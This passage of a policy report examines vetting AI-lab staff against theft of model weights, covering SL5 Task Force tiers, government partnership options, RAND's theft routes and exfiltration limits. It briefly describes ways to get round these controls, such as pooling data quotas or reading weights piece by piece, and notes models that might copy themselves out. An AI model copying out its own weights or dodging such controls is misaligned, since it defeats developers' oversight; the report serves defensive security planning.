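Some incidents may have been recorded late or under the wrong guideline, which would make these figures too high. Continuous vetting should also have improved the figure for arrests since then. But the historical leak rate comes from a system in which the government ignored much of what it already knew. An employer could do better than that system, without any new methods, by acting on every failed drug test.

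It is much harder to show whether the stricter programmes prevent more leaks, because they cover few people. At Herbig's rate, a programme of 10,000 people would have one known case about every 200 years. If it went twenty years without a case, we could say with 95 per cent confidence only that its true rate was below about 15 per million per year, 30 times the known rate for cleared people in general. A clean record in a small programme is therefore almost no evidence that its vetting is better, and the same will be true of any AI developer that points to a few years without a theft.

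The upper bound needs correcting for people who already have access. A small employer could plausibly do better with them than the clearance system does, because its managers see the same few dozen people every day and can move someone to other work on a mild suspicion. The extra checks in the reliability programmes are mostly this kind of close observation and early reassignment, and they address the failure in the Teixeira and Ivins cases, where people saw warning signs and nothing happened.

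The bound still holds as a working assumption for the decision to let someone in. The polygraph is the main check agencies have tried adding at that stage, and it has not proved accurate enough to rely on. Jaros and colleagues found that most offenders turned against their employer only after they were hired, and described thorough background investigations as "just the start of a comprehensive security program".

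## What vetting is being built for AI staff outside the clearance system?

The most detailed plan is for a private vetting system modelled on security clearances, drafted with help from security staff at the leading AI developers. Its drafters doubt that it can keep out a spy sent by a major power. The US government has offered to help developers vet their staff, but as of early December 2026 no agency appears to have announced a programme. For now, developers do their own checks and publish almost nothing about them.

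### Five tiers of staff

The plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025 to make RAND's highest security level achievable by 2028 or 2029. It describes itself in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* as part of the Institute for Security and Technology, and it has a working group on personnel security. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They thank security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, who do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

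Under the standard, a developer assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to the most capable models and to critical infrastructure. The developer reviews these levels every year. Each level includes the obligations of the one below it and adds more.

| Tier | Checks before access | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Private SF-86, basic checks | Confidentiality and monitoring |
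| SenL-3 | Private SF-86, deeper checks | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The same, plus interviews with the applicant and referees | Giving notice of travel, joint approval of critical actions |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4 | Special rules for people who look after the weights, restrictions after leaving |

The "Private SF-86" is a long disclosure form modelled on the government's questionnaire. The developer can check the answers only against sources that a private company may lawfully use.

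Suppose an engineer joins a developer to look after the servers that hold its best model, a SenL-5 job. She fills in the form, and an interviewer questions her and her referees. Once she starts work, the developer closely monitors what she does on the most sensitive systems. Thirteen months later it screens her again, or sooner if she changes role or the monitoring raises a concern. A colleague at SenL-1 has occasional criminal-record checks and account audits, and is screened again every 18 months.

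These intervals are much shorter than the five or ten years between the government's old reinvestigations. A company with 5,300 employees, all at SenL-1, would have to rescreen about 3,500 a year, mostly through quick record checks. At DCSA's prices, interviewing one SenL-5 employee and five referees would cost $3,259, so rescreening 50 SenL-5 employees every 13 months would cost about $150,000 a year.

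Suppliers' staff who develop hardware or other critical components also receive a sensitivity level. The standard requires an insider-threat programme that involves the developer's security, legal and personnel departments and can suspend a person's access when warning signs appear. Several of the agencies described earlier lacked a process for turning warnings into suspended access.

Thiergart and colleagues leave much of the detail to a separate SenL Framework Document, including the criteria for accepting or rejecting someone and the safeguards for people who start work before vetting is complete. The system's strictness will depend heavily on those criteria.

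### The task force's own doubts

Thiergart and colleagues call the five tiers the strongest approximation of a government clearance that is feasible for the private sector. They also call private vetting "inherently limited", and the first open question in their draft is whether it can be sufficient at all. They have in mind a state attacker that can put the equivalent of a thousand experts and up to $1 billion into one operation lasting several years. Such a state could easily afford to send a recruit with a good degree, a clean record and well-prepared referees.

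They suggest three ways to involve the government: classified contracts, shared information and new legal powers. A classified contract would help vet only the employees who need classified information to work on it.

The task force updated the standard in June, and the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* now describes two routes. In the first, a developer formally partners with the government, which investigates the developer's staff and decides each case. This gives the strongest assurance but may require new legislation. In the second, the developer uses the SenL tiers without the government, although shared government information would make them much more effective. The updated requirement no longer mentions the Private SF-86 or the interviews, and the task force now describes vetting at the highest tiers as an active area of research. The details in the March draft may therefore change.

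The government route is also too slow for the task force's timetable. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, but a contractor's employee waited about eight months for a Top Secret clearance in mid-2026. A developer that chose this route would have to start vetting before it decided to pursue SL5.

### What a private investigator lacks

Private employers do not have the government's intelligence files, which may show from intercepted messages or a defector's account that a foreign official has been meeting an engineer. They usually have only what the engineer tells them, public records and interviews with people who agree to talk.

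Companies also cannot punish lies as the government can. A deliberate lie on the SF-86 is a federal crime, but an applicant who lies on a company's form normally risks only losing the job. So applicants with something to hide have less reason to admit it, and admissions are among the most useful information an investigator gets.

A recent arrest at OpenAI illustrates both problems. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested a Saudi engineer at the company and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, says he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. A court filing alleges that he also used an internal AI tool to find out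 which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The charge is unproven. As of mid-October he had not been charged with espionage, and the government had not said whether he acted alone, according to Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

An ordinary check on the engineer would probably have found nothing wrong. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) report in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* that he had attended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Meta, obtained permanent residence and lived in the United States for more than a decade. He was also a part-time partner in a venture fund that invests in Middle Eastern technology.

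The SenL-3 rules on foreign contacts and second jobs would have covered both the fund and the royal contact. If he had reported them, OpenAI could have asked questions and limited his access. Otherwise, the rules would have helped only if someone else noticed them. Many honest engineers have similar ties, so the fund alone would have been weak grounds for suspicion.

### California's disclosure law

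California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) lets candidates ask for a copy of an outside firm's report on them, which causes trouble when the firm is checking for espionage. Suppose the firm discovers that a candidate's former business partner works for a foreign intelligence service. If the candidate is a spy, the report shows which contact exposed him, and the service can hide that kind of link better when it prepares the next recruit. This is the danger behind Lyons's complaint to the Senate committee.

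The law also protects honest candidates from mistakes in the report. An investigator may confuse a candidate with someone of the same name, or treat an old academic collaboration as a current one. A candidate who never sees the report cannot correct it and may not know why the offer was withdrawn.

ICRAA's duties apply when an employer uses a third party's report, so a developer with its own investigators could avoid at least some of those duties. Other state rules on privacy and automated decisions would still apply. The developer would also hold the most sensitive findings itself, which an outside firm could otherwise keep.

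Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings, or that Congress could override ICRAA's procedures only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. The override is more practical for a developer that wants to act alone, but either remedy could leave a rejected candidate with no explanation. People who lose a clearance can usually appeal, and a similar right, perhaps before a reviewer allowed to see the secret evidence, would make both remedies fairer.

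### The government's offer

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on AI and national security. Section 4(c) gave the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI.

The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises that test AI systems, joint security research, better protection for data centres, and technical support like that given to defence contractors. The agencies could therefore carry out the order without vetting anyone. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* that companies can also decline.

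The memorandum does not specify who would investigate, who would pay, what criteria would apply or whether non-citizens could take part. It also does not change the rules on who can get a clearance. Government help could range from advice on writing a questionnaire to a full investigation. As a middle option, a developer could submit the names of people about to gain access to the weights, and the government could search its intelligence files for them. That would fill the largest gap in private vetting and cost far less than interviewing neighbours, but it would find only people the government already had reason to notice.

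The 120 days ended on 3 October. Four days earlier, the White House had published an accord in which the leaders of six technology companies promised four layers of controls and audits: internal monitoring, a dedicated internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026) describes these layers as concerning what the models can do and whether they behave as intended. None of them covers staff vetting. The agencies may have begun to help with vetting in private, since an intelligence agency has little reason to publicize which companies' employees it is checking.

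The memorandum may lead to some vetting indirectly. It orders officials to start setting up a reserve of AI specialists from outside government to help agencies with national security problems. Members who need classified information would need clearances, and an agency would have a reason to sponsor them. Their employers would then have a few staff who had passed a government investigation, though these might not be the people who handle the weights.

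### Proposals in Congress

An intelligence authorisation bill considered by Congress would have the Director of National Intelligence work on AI security with AI developers, researchers and other agencies. ClearanceJobs predicted that the bill would make vetting more important and extend counterintelligence from secure government rooms to AI laboratories. But the cooperation the bill calls for would not by itself entitle a developer to have anyone investigated.

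Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework must cover insider threats, among other risks, so defence contracts may come to require staff checks. The section does not make employees who work only on a developer's commercial models eligible for clearance investigations.

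Others want the government to do more. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5, with personnel security as one of its main areas of work. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called in April for a faster route to citizenship for foreign AI workers, according to Dwoskin and colleagues. Faster citizenship would remove one legal obstacle to clearances, but a new citizen would still need a sponsor and a classified job.

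### How experts rank vetting

Gekker and colleagues surveyed more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, who proposed and ranked priorities through interviews and a workshop. Background checks ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. These checks would adapt government methods for access to sensitive AI, and Gekker and colleagues group them with other work that needs cooperation between companies and the state.

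The same experts ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Private vetting is weak largely because employers lack this information. A developer that knew which recruiters, front companies and false identities foreign intelligence services were using could improve its existing checks without copying the whole clearance system. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing AI first for importance, and such a strategy would also reduce the number of spies that vetting has to catch.

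The findings rest on twenty-odd opinions rather than measurements, and nobody has tested whether adapted checks prevent theft. Some contributors also have a commercial interest. Irregular, the company that led the work with RAND, sells security testing, and specifications for top-level testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict, and RAND sent the paper to independent reviewers who knew about it.

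### What developers do now

Constantin reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. The company has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its staff. In its stock-market filing, it warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join, which no check at hiring can prevent. Its privacy notice lists background-check information among the data it collects on applicants.

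OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years its head of corporate security. It has also installed turnstiles and screened-off areas in its offices. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures are mostly physical barriers, which limit what people can reach but give the company no information about them.

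Counterintelligence hiring at AI companies appears to have grown quickly. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for this work between January and mid-November 2026, after hiring 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

If all 56 of Anthropic's recruits have stayed, it has about one for every 95 employees and pays them a total of $11 million to $28 million a year. That is much more than the $2.9 million it would cost to run Tier 5 clearance investigations on the 500 people closest to the weights. The figures come from a workforce data company that sorts jobs into broad categories, so some of the recruits may track outside hackers rather than check staff.

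Experienced people are harder to find than funding. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand for them exceeds supply. If every developer adopted the SenL tiers at once, they would compete for the same few former investigators, and some might hire investigators away from the government.

No leading developer appears to have published its vetting criteria, the number of people it turns away, or how often it rechecks staff. The government publishes its thirteen clearance guidelines, so outsiders can at least judge whether the criteria are sensible. Secrecy about methods makes it harder for a spy to prepare, but it also prevents outsiders from telling a thorough system from a weak one.

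Former OpenAI employees have been more critical of its security. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that staff had been warning managers and the board about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps the model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict access controls. One of the sources said OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security in August.

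Executives are especially hard for a company to vet, because the people who would investigate them work for them. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that companies should give others a way to intervene when the boss will not listen. The SenL tiers apply to every position, including the chief executive's, but someone must still have the authority to refuse the chief executive access, as the government does in a cleared company.

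### Objections from employees

The March draft would require every employee to fill in the Private SF-86, including those with only ordinary office access. Some would have to reveal debts, drug use or illness to an employer that also decides their pay and promotion. The law bars defence contractors from using SF-86 answers for other purposes, but a private employer would have to impose such a rule on itself, and employees would have to trust the employer to follow it.

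The developer could reduce the intrusion by asking fewer people, as in Just Security's plan, which reserves the detailed questionnaire for the few with the most sensitive access. This design is better because the questionnaire adds little protection when the person filling it in cannot reach the weights. The task force may go further because some junior employees will later move into sensitive jobs, but the developer could give them the questionnaire then.

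Monitoring may also discourage criticism. The SL5 standard builds on a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which lists disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues as possible signs of an insider threat. The OpenAI employees who complained about weak security could have fit that description. If staff expect a complaint to put them under suspicion, they will report fewer problems, including the odd behaviour by colleagues that insider-threat programmes rely on them to report. NIST recommends involving lawyers and privacy officials in such monitoring. A developer could also keep complaints about the company out of the programme's records unless they come with a breach of security rules.

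The restrictions on SenL-5 staff after they leave could be hard to enforce. California generally voids agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. A lasting duty of secrecy would be easier to defend than a ban on taking another AI job, but it would do less to stop a former employee from using what they remember.

Vetting also risks casting suspicion on people because of their ethnicity. When the Pentagon planned to use AI to check the professors it funds for ties to China, some academics feared a repeat of the China Initiative, in which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026). Critics of the Pentagon's plan warned that software can misread when a research partnership took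 place and what it involved.

David Cattler, who led DCSA until 2025, replied that automated tools help find patterns in large amounts of data, but that human analysts must assess context and intent. That rule is sensible, but an AI developer will be tempted to break it because running a model over thousands of publications is far cheaper than hiring an experienced analyst. Human review won't fully solve the problem either, since people also brought the China Initiative's cases. An employer could check for bias by comparing how often its reviewers clear flagged employees of different backgrounds. If they clear nearly all the flagged employees of Chinese origin, the software is probably flagging ancestry or ordinary academic ties instead of risk.

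## Would clearance-level vetting keep model weights from leaking?

Clearance-level vetting would make a leak of model weights less likely, but it could not prevent one on its own. It does little against hackers or employees who leak on principle. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines can also limit how fast data leaves them, so one insider would need years to remove a full copy. A host that sends copies to outside researchers loses that protection and depends almost entirely on choosing the right people.

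### How weights differ from classified documents

Clearances mostly protect documents and what people learn from them. Model weights differ from documents in several ways, and only some of the differences make vetting more important.

| Feature | Classified documents | Model weights | Effect on the need for vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one theft yields | Usually part of the picture | A complete working model | Raises it |
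| Response to a theft | An agency can change codes or plans | The developer cannot alter stolen copies | Raises it |
| How long the secret keeps its value | Sometimes decades | Often months | Lowers it |
| Size | Small enough to photograph | About a terabyte or more | Lowers it |
| Daily use | Staff must read the document | Most staff never need to read the file | Lowers it |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that a thief with the weights of a leading model can use it at once, without further research. The thief does need computers to run the model and a description of its structure, though RAND thinks an expert might infer the structure from the weights. Anyone who receives a copy can easily pass on another. A developer that turns away nine would-be leakers can therefore still lose control of its weights if it gives a tenth access.

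Theft matters less to the developer as time passes, because stolen weights lose most of their value once a better model is free to download. This happened to LLaMA within five months. But a dangerous ability can keep its value for longer, because a model that could help someone make a weapon is just as useful for that after better models appear.

The size of model weights also makes them harder to leak. Teixeira typed out some intelligence reports and photographed others, but nobody could copy weights that way, because a terabyte of plain text would fill about 500 million pages.

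Most engineers can do their jobs without reading the weights. The main exceptions are people who debug a model or study how the numbers inside it produce its behaviour. According to RAND, much of the popular software for this work gives the user full access to the weights. These people need the closest vetting unless the developer can change their tools to limit that access.

### What happened under lighter checks

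By 8 March 2023, twelve days after Meta announced LLaMA, the press was reporting that the weights meant for approved researchers had leaked online.

Clearance-level vetting would have prevented that leak, but only because it is slow. If each applicant had waited 243 days, nobody outside Meta would have had the file in March. It is much less clear that an investigator would have identified the leaker. Whoever put the weights online gave them away, so money was probably not the motive, and an investigator can learn little from a credit report or a list of foreign contacts about whether someone wants to share a model publicly.

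In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that one of the company's models had leaked from a customer. Vetting Mistral's own employees would have made no difference, because the customer already had the file. Mistral would have had to vet everyone at the customer who could open it, and it had far less control over those people than over its own staff. Keeping the weights and letting the customer use the model remotely would have been a more direct safeguard.

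The third case is Linwei Ding, the former Google employee whom a jury convicted in early 2026 of stealing AI secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the 2025 indictment, in which prosecutors accused him of uploading proprietary technical information and then going on to start a technology company, to illustrate the risk from people who leave. The clearance rules would have excluded Ding as a Chinese national before any investigator looked at his conduct. An American with the same plan could have passed, particularly if he formed it after he was hired. The uploads were better evidence than anything in Ding's past, and a company can look for uploads on its own systems.

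The clearance system's delays and citizenship rule would probably have changed the outcome for LLaMA and for Ding. But there is no good reason to think the investigation itself would have exposed the person responsible in either case.

### Thefts that need no disloyal employee

In 2024 RAND listed 38 ways someone could steal model weights. It included a method if it found evidence of real attacks, or if the experts it consulted thought such attacks were likely or knew of secret ones.

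| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that nobody has updated |
| Stealing login credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Breaking access controls | 4 | Exploiting weak encryption |
| Going around access controls | 3 | Finding a poorly protected backup |
| Attacking the AI system | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
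| Reaching closed networks or data | 3 | Tapping a cable |
| Physical access | 7 | Posing as a cleaner |
| Suppliers | 3 | Hacking a company that holds the data |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

Thirty-three of the 38 routes can work without a disloyal employee. Two of the remaining five go through the organisation itself, for example when an investor uses a stake to demand access or when executives agree to provide it. Ordinary staff vetting is therefore directly relevant to only three routes: bribery and persuasion, extortion, and planting a recruit.

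These counts do not measure how often each kind of theft happens. An insider can also help with many of the other routes, such as by plugging in a device that lets hackers reach a closed network. But RAND's experts rated many of the outside routes as realistic, and closing one route does not make the others harder to use.

Honest employees cause some of these breaches through mistakes that someone with a Top Secret clearance can also make. Hackers got into LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, through a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee had not installed the update.

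Networks used only by cleared people can still connect to the internet by accident. Many Secret and Top Secret networks run automatic tests to check that they are cut off from it. One expert told RAND that such networks make unintended connections about 300 times a year. A capable attacker could use one of those connections without recruiting anyone.

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the list to cover the theft of research ideas and arrived at 44 routes. Six are new, including former employees, people who draw out secrets in conversation, and people who read a researcher's screen over their shoulder. Most of the additions matter little for weights, which nobody can memorise or read off a screen.

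Personnel vetting does not cover AI agents that can access the weights, although Thiergart and colleagues treat models that might copy themselves out as "a distinct form of insider threat".

### Ideas that leave in people's heads

A developer can lose its lead even if its weights never leak, because its researchers carry its algorithmic insights in their heads. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

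Stolen weights give the thief one model that soon falls behind, whereas a stolen research idea can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. A rival that learned about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, before anyone published the method could have improved all its later models. An idea is useful only to someone with the computers and engineers to apply it, so a criminal gang might prefer the weights, while a rival state might prefer the idea.

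Limits on data transfer cannot stop a researcher from describing a training method over dinner. Some of the most valuable insights fit into a few sentences, and the twenty experts consulted for the study worried most about human sources. Much of the danger comes from loyal people who say too much at conferences, where researchers expect to discuss their work openly. A foreign agent can pose as a fellow researcher and steer the conversation, and the employee may never realise that anything secret came up. Training might make employees more discreet, but a background investigation does not.

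The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is to divide knowledge into compartments, much as intelligence agencies do. In their example, a researcher who chooses training data needs to know how a colleague's secret training recipe responds to different data mixtures. In an open company, the colleague posts the whole recipe in a chat channel that dozens of people can read. A company with compartments would give her only a summary of how the results vary with the data. That is all she needs, and she could not take the recipe with her if she later left for a competitor.

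Compartments also limit a planted recruit to seeing one part of the work, but identifying the recruit is harder. At the highest level of protection, the study proposes restricting the most sensitive insights to people who hold a clearance or have passed an equivalent check, which it calls a "more direct (though still imperfect)" defence. It would also ban remote work on those insights, restrict travel and perhaps require staff to live on site. Few researchers would accept such terms while they could get ordinary jobs elsewhere.

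Vetting is therefore more useful for protecting ideas than weights, because a developer has fewer technical ways to protect ideas. But vetting for this purpose has to cover many more people, and it cannot control how they use what they know after they resign. Some insights stay valuable for only a few weeks, so a developer could save money by protecting only those that rivals are unlikely to discover soon.

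### What clearance-level vetting would add

A thorough investigation can discourage theft before it finds anything. Someone planning to steal may not apply, and an employee who has listed their relatives, addresses and foreign contacts knows that investigators would have a good starting point if they stole anything. RAND recommends telling staff that the company records their use of the weights and will prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files. Having staff sign a statement acknowledging this appears to make them more careful.

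Clearance-level vetting would not add to the threat of prison. Teixeira got 15 years for sharing national defence information, which would have been a crime even without his clearance. A commercial developer's weights are normally unclassified, so an employee who stole them would mainly face trade-secret charges, as Ding did, whether or not the employee had been vetted. The penalties for leaking classified information would apply in full only if the government classified the weights.

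Vetting is more useful against pressure, because an investigator can often find the debts or relatives abroad that someone might exploit. The developer can then give the applicant different work, which protects honest employees as well as the company. However, most known offenders who stole for money did so out of greed and were not in debt.

Some pressure on employees begins only after they are hired. RAND describes one method in which an agent persuades an employee to break a minor rule, perhaps by copying a harmless file. The agent then says this was a serious offence and threatens to report it unless the employee does more. An investigation before hiring could not have found that weakness. An employer can reduce the danger by letting people admit small mistakes without losing their jobs. For the highest level of security, RAND also recommends bodyguards and counterintelligence support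 for staff who handle sensitive material.

The argument for vetting is strongest for the few people who can copy the complete weights file. Tier 5 investigations of twenty people would cost only about $118,000. For SL3 and above, RAND already recommends extensive screening every six months for everyone with access to the weights. That is ten times as often as the government used to reinvestigate Top Secret holders, though a private employer's screening would be less thorough.

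### Whom it would miss

People who leak on principle are the hardest to catch. An employer that rejected every researcher with strong views on openness or the pace of progress would lose a lot of good staff, almost none of whom would ever steal anything.

A foreign intelligence service can exploit these beliefs without revealing itself. RAND explains that a recruiter can hide who they work for and invent a cause to suit the target. The recruiter might pose as a campaigner for open science to an employee who wants more openness, or suggest a leak as a way to slow the company down to one who fears rapid progress. The employee could believe they were acting for the public good and sincerely tell an investigator that they had never helped a foreign government.

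States can also train people before they apply to AI companies. This costs more than bribing someone, but the companies look for similar qualifications, so one well-prepared candidate can apply to several. A state could train an agent years before choosing a target, and would make sure the agent had a clean record.

Vetting may also make an employer overconfident. Managers who assume that cleared colleagues are safe may dismiss warnings or approve requests without reading them. RAND guards against this by requiring independent layers of security, each of which must hold even if all the others have failed. It asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Vetting could hardly count as one of these layers, because one mistaken approval defeats it.

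None of this makes vetting useless. It removes some risky people, and the remaining defences have to assume that it missed others.

### Limiting what one insider can take

The simplest limit is on the number of people. RAND suggests different caps for different kinds of access at SL3:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with a limit on how much data comes out.
- 50 people may work directly with the weights in an isolated room.
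- 20 people may make copies.

These caps are higher than the low tens that some of its experts wanted, but they separate the many people who need to experiment with the model from the few who need to move it.

Requiring two people to approve each copy gives further protection. Suppose each of the twenty has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to steal the weights while the model is valuable. The chance that at least one is willing is 18 per cent. The chance that at least two are is 1.7 per cent, and those two would still have to find each other. This assumes that people act independently and that approvers pay attention. Snowden's colleagues trusted him with their login details, and a second approver who signs whatever a friend asks for adds very little protection.

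Thiergart and colleagues would require two authorised people to be present at all times in any area with access to protected weights. For operations on the weights themselves, at least one approver would have to come from the most heavily vetted tier of staff. They justify dual approval partly by the limits of private vetting, which is sensible because the rule is most valuable when the employer cannot be sure of anyone.

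The design puts the weights in an enclave, a small isolated network inside a larger network that has no internet connection. Each enclave sits in a single building. Engineers cannot type commands freely inside it, and every program must pass testing and carry a digital signature before it runs. Code that looks harmless can still leak the model. In RAND's example, a program reads one weight at a time, and an engineer who runs it often enough will have the whole file.

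The last barrier is a physical limit on outgoing data. The time a thief needs is:

time = size of the file ÷ rate at which data can leave

An ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, so copying a one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes. If the connection allows only 400 kilobytes an hour, one of the limits RAND suggests, the copy takes about 285 years.

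A thief may not need the full file, because models usually still work reasonably well when each weight is stored in 4 bits. If the original uses 16 bits, the 4-bit version is 250 gigabytes. The table applies several of RAND's suggested limits to both sizes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full file (1,000 GB) | 4-bit version (250 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| None (10 gigabits per second) | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
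| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 71 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month for one researcher | 83 years | 21 years |
| The same for 50 researchers who pool their quotas | 20 months | 5 months |
| SL4: 5 per cent of the file a year in total | 20 years | 5 years |
| SL5: 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network | 20 months | 5 months |

The limits work very well against one person but less well against a group or a hacker who controls many accounts. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1 per cent of the file's size per year, but fifty researchers who used their full monthly quotas would remove 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model. The developer therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each person. The SL5 figure also looks generous for a model of this size. SL5's protection comes mainly from requiring several people to review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network.

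Even part of a model may be worth stealing. Many models divide their work among specialised sections, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide a dangerous ability. It advises developers to set their limits as if the file were at least ten times smaller than it is. On that assumption, the fifty pooled quotas would yield a usable copy of a one-terabyte model in two months.

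The method fails if a small model becomes dangerous, or if the useful output is nearly as large as the weights. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest ways to reduce the output, such as discarding a model's intermediate reasoning and exporting only its answers. Their limit could also make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data on hand-carried encrypted drives. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

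The figures support the first group when the threat is a single insider. A cap that lengthens the theft from 13 minutes to several decades does not depend on knowing anyone's motives. It also gives the developer time to notice, since the thief would have to keep removing data for months on end without being detected.

### Hosted access or a copy

An outside researcher with hosted access uses a model that stays on the developer's machines, while one who receives the weights file can copy it in minutes on a computer the developer has never inspected.

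| Safeguard | Hosted access | A copy of the file |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | Yes | No |
| Two-person approval for further copies | Yes | No |
| Monitoring | Yes | Only if the recipient's institution does it |
| Ending access | The developer closes the account | The developer can only ask for deletion |
| Vetting | One protection among several | The main protection |

The clearance system does not rely on trust alone, since even a cleared consultant cannot take classified material home. A host that investigated researchers as thoroughly as the government does, and then emailed them a link to the weights, would copy the system's vetting but not its controls on where material is kept. It would also fall short of RAND's SL4, which forbids any third-party access to the weights.

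Each additional copy also increases the risk from hackers. Suppose a host approves researchers at 200 institutions, and each institution has a 1 per cent chance per year of a break-in that exposes the file. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 87 per cent, even if every researcher is honest. The host could require secure storage, but it would have to inspect 200 computer systems to know whether the institutions complied.

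Marking each copy of the weights would help a little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend giving each user's copy of sensitive data a unique hidden marker so that a leak can be traced. If a host managed to do this with weights, the markers would discourage researchers who value their careers, but not someone willing to take the blame. Tracing a leak also would not recover the leaked weights.

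Hosted access also has weaknesses. A user can collect many answers and train another model to imitate the original, or try to work out some of the weights from the answers. The experts disagreed about how far such attacks could go. The developer can at least limit requests and look for suspicious patterns across accounts, which it cannot do once the researcher has the file.

Many experiments that seem to require a copy of the weights could run on the host's machines. In one arrangement that RAND describes, approved users upload their code, run it on the machines that hold the weights and receive a limited amount of output. A limit of one gigabyte a month would allow about 500,000 pages of text, which is plenty for most test results. It may be too little for researchers who study the model's internal activity in detail. They could do more of the analysis before exporting anything, or visit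 an isolated room on the developer's premises.

A sealed device may one day offer a compromise. RAND proposed a tamper-proof machine that a university could keep in its own laboratory. It would hold the weights, answer questions and allow limited retraining, but could not release the file. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device. The security features of current AI chips are not an adequate substitute. Thiergart and colleagues note that chipmakers do not claim these features protect against physical attacks, and a dishonest researcher with the machine in the laboratory would have plenty of time to attempt one.
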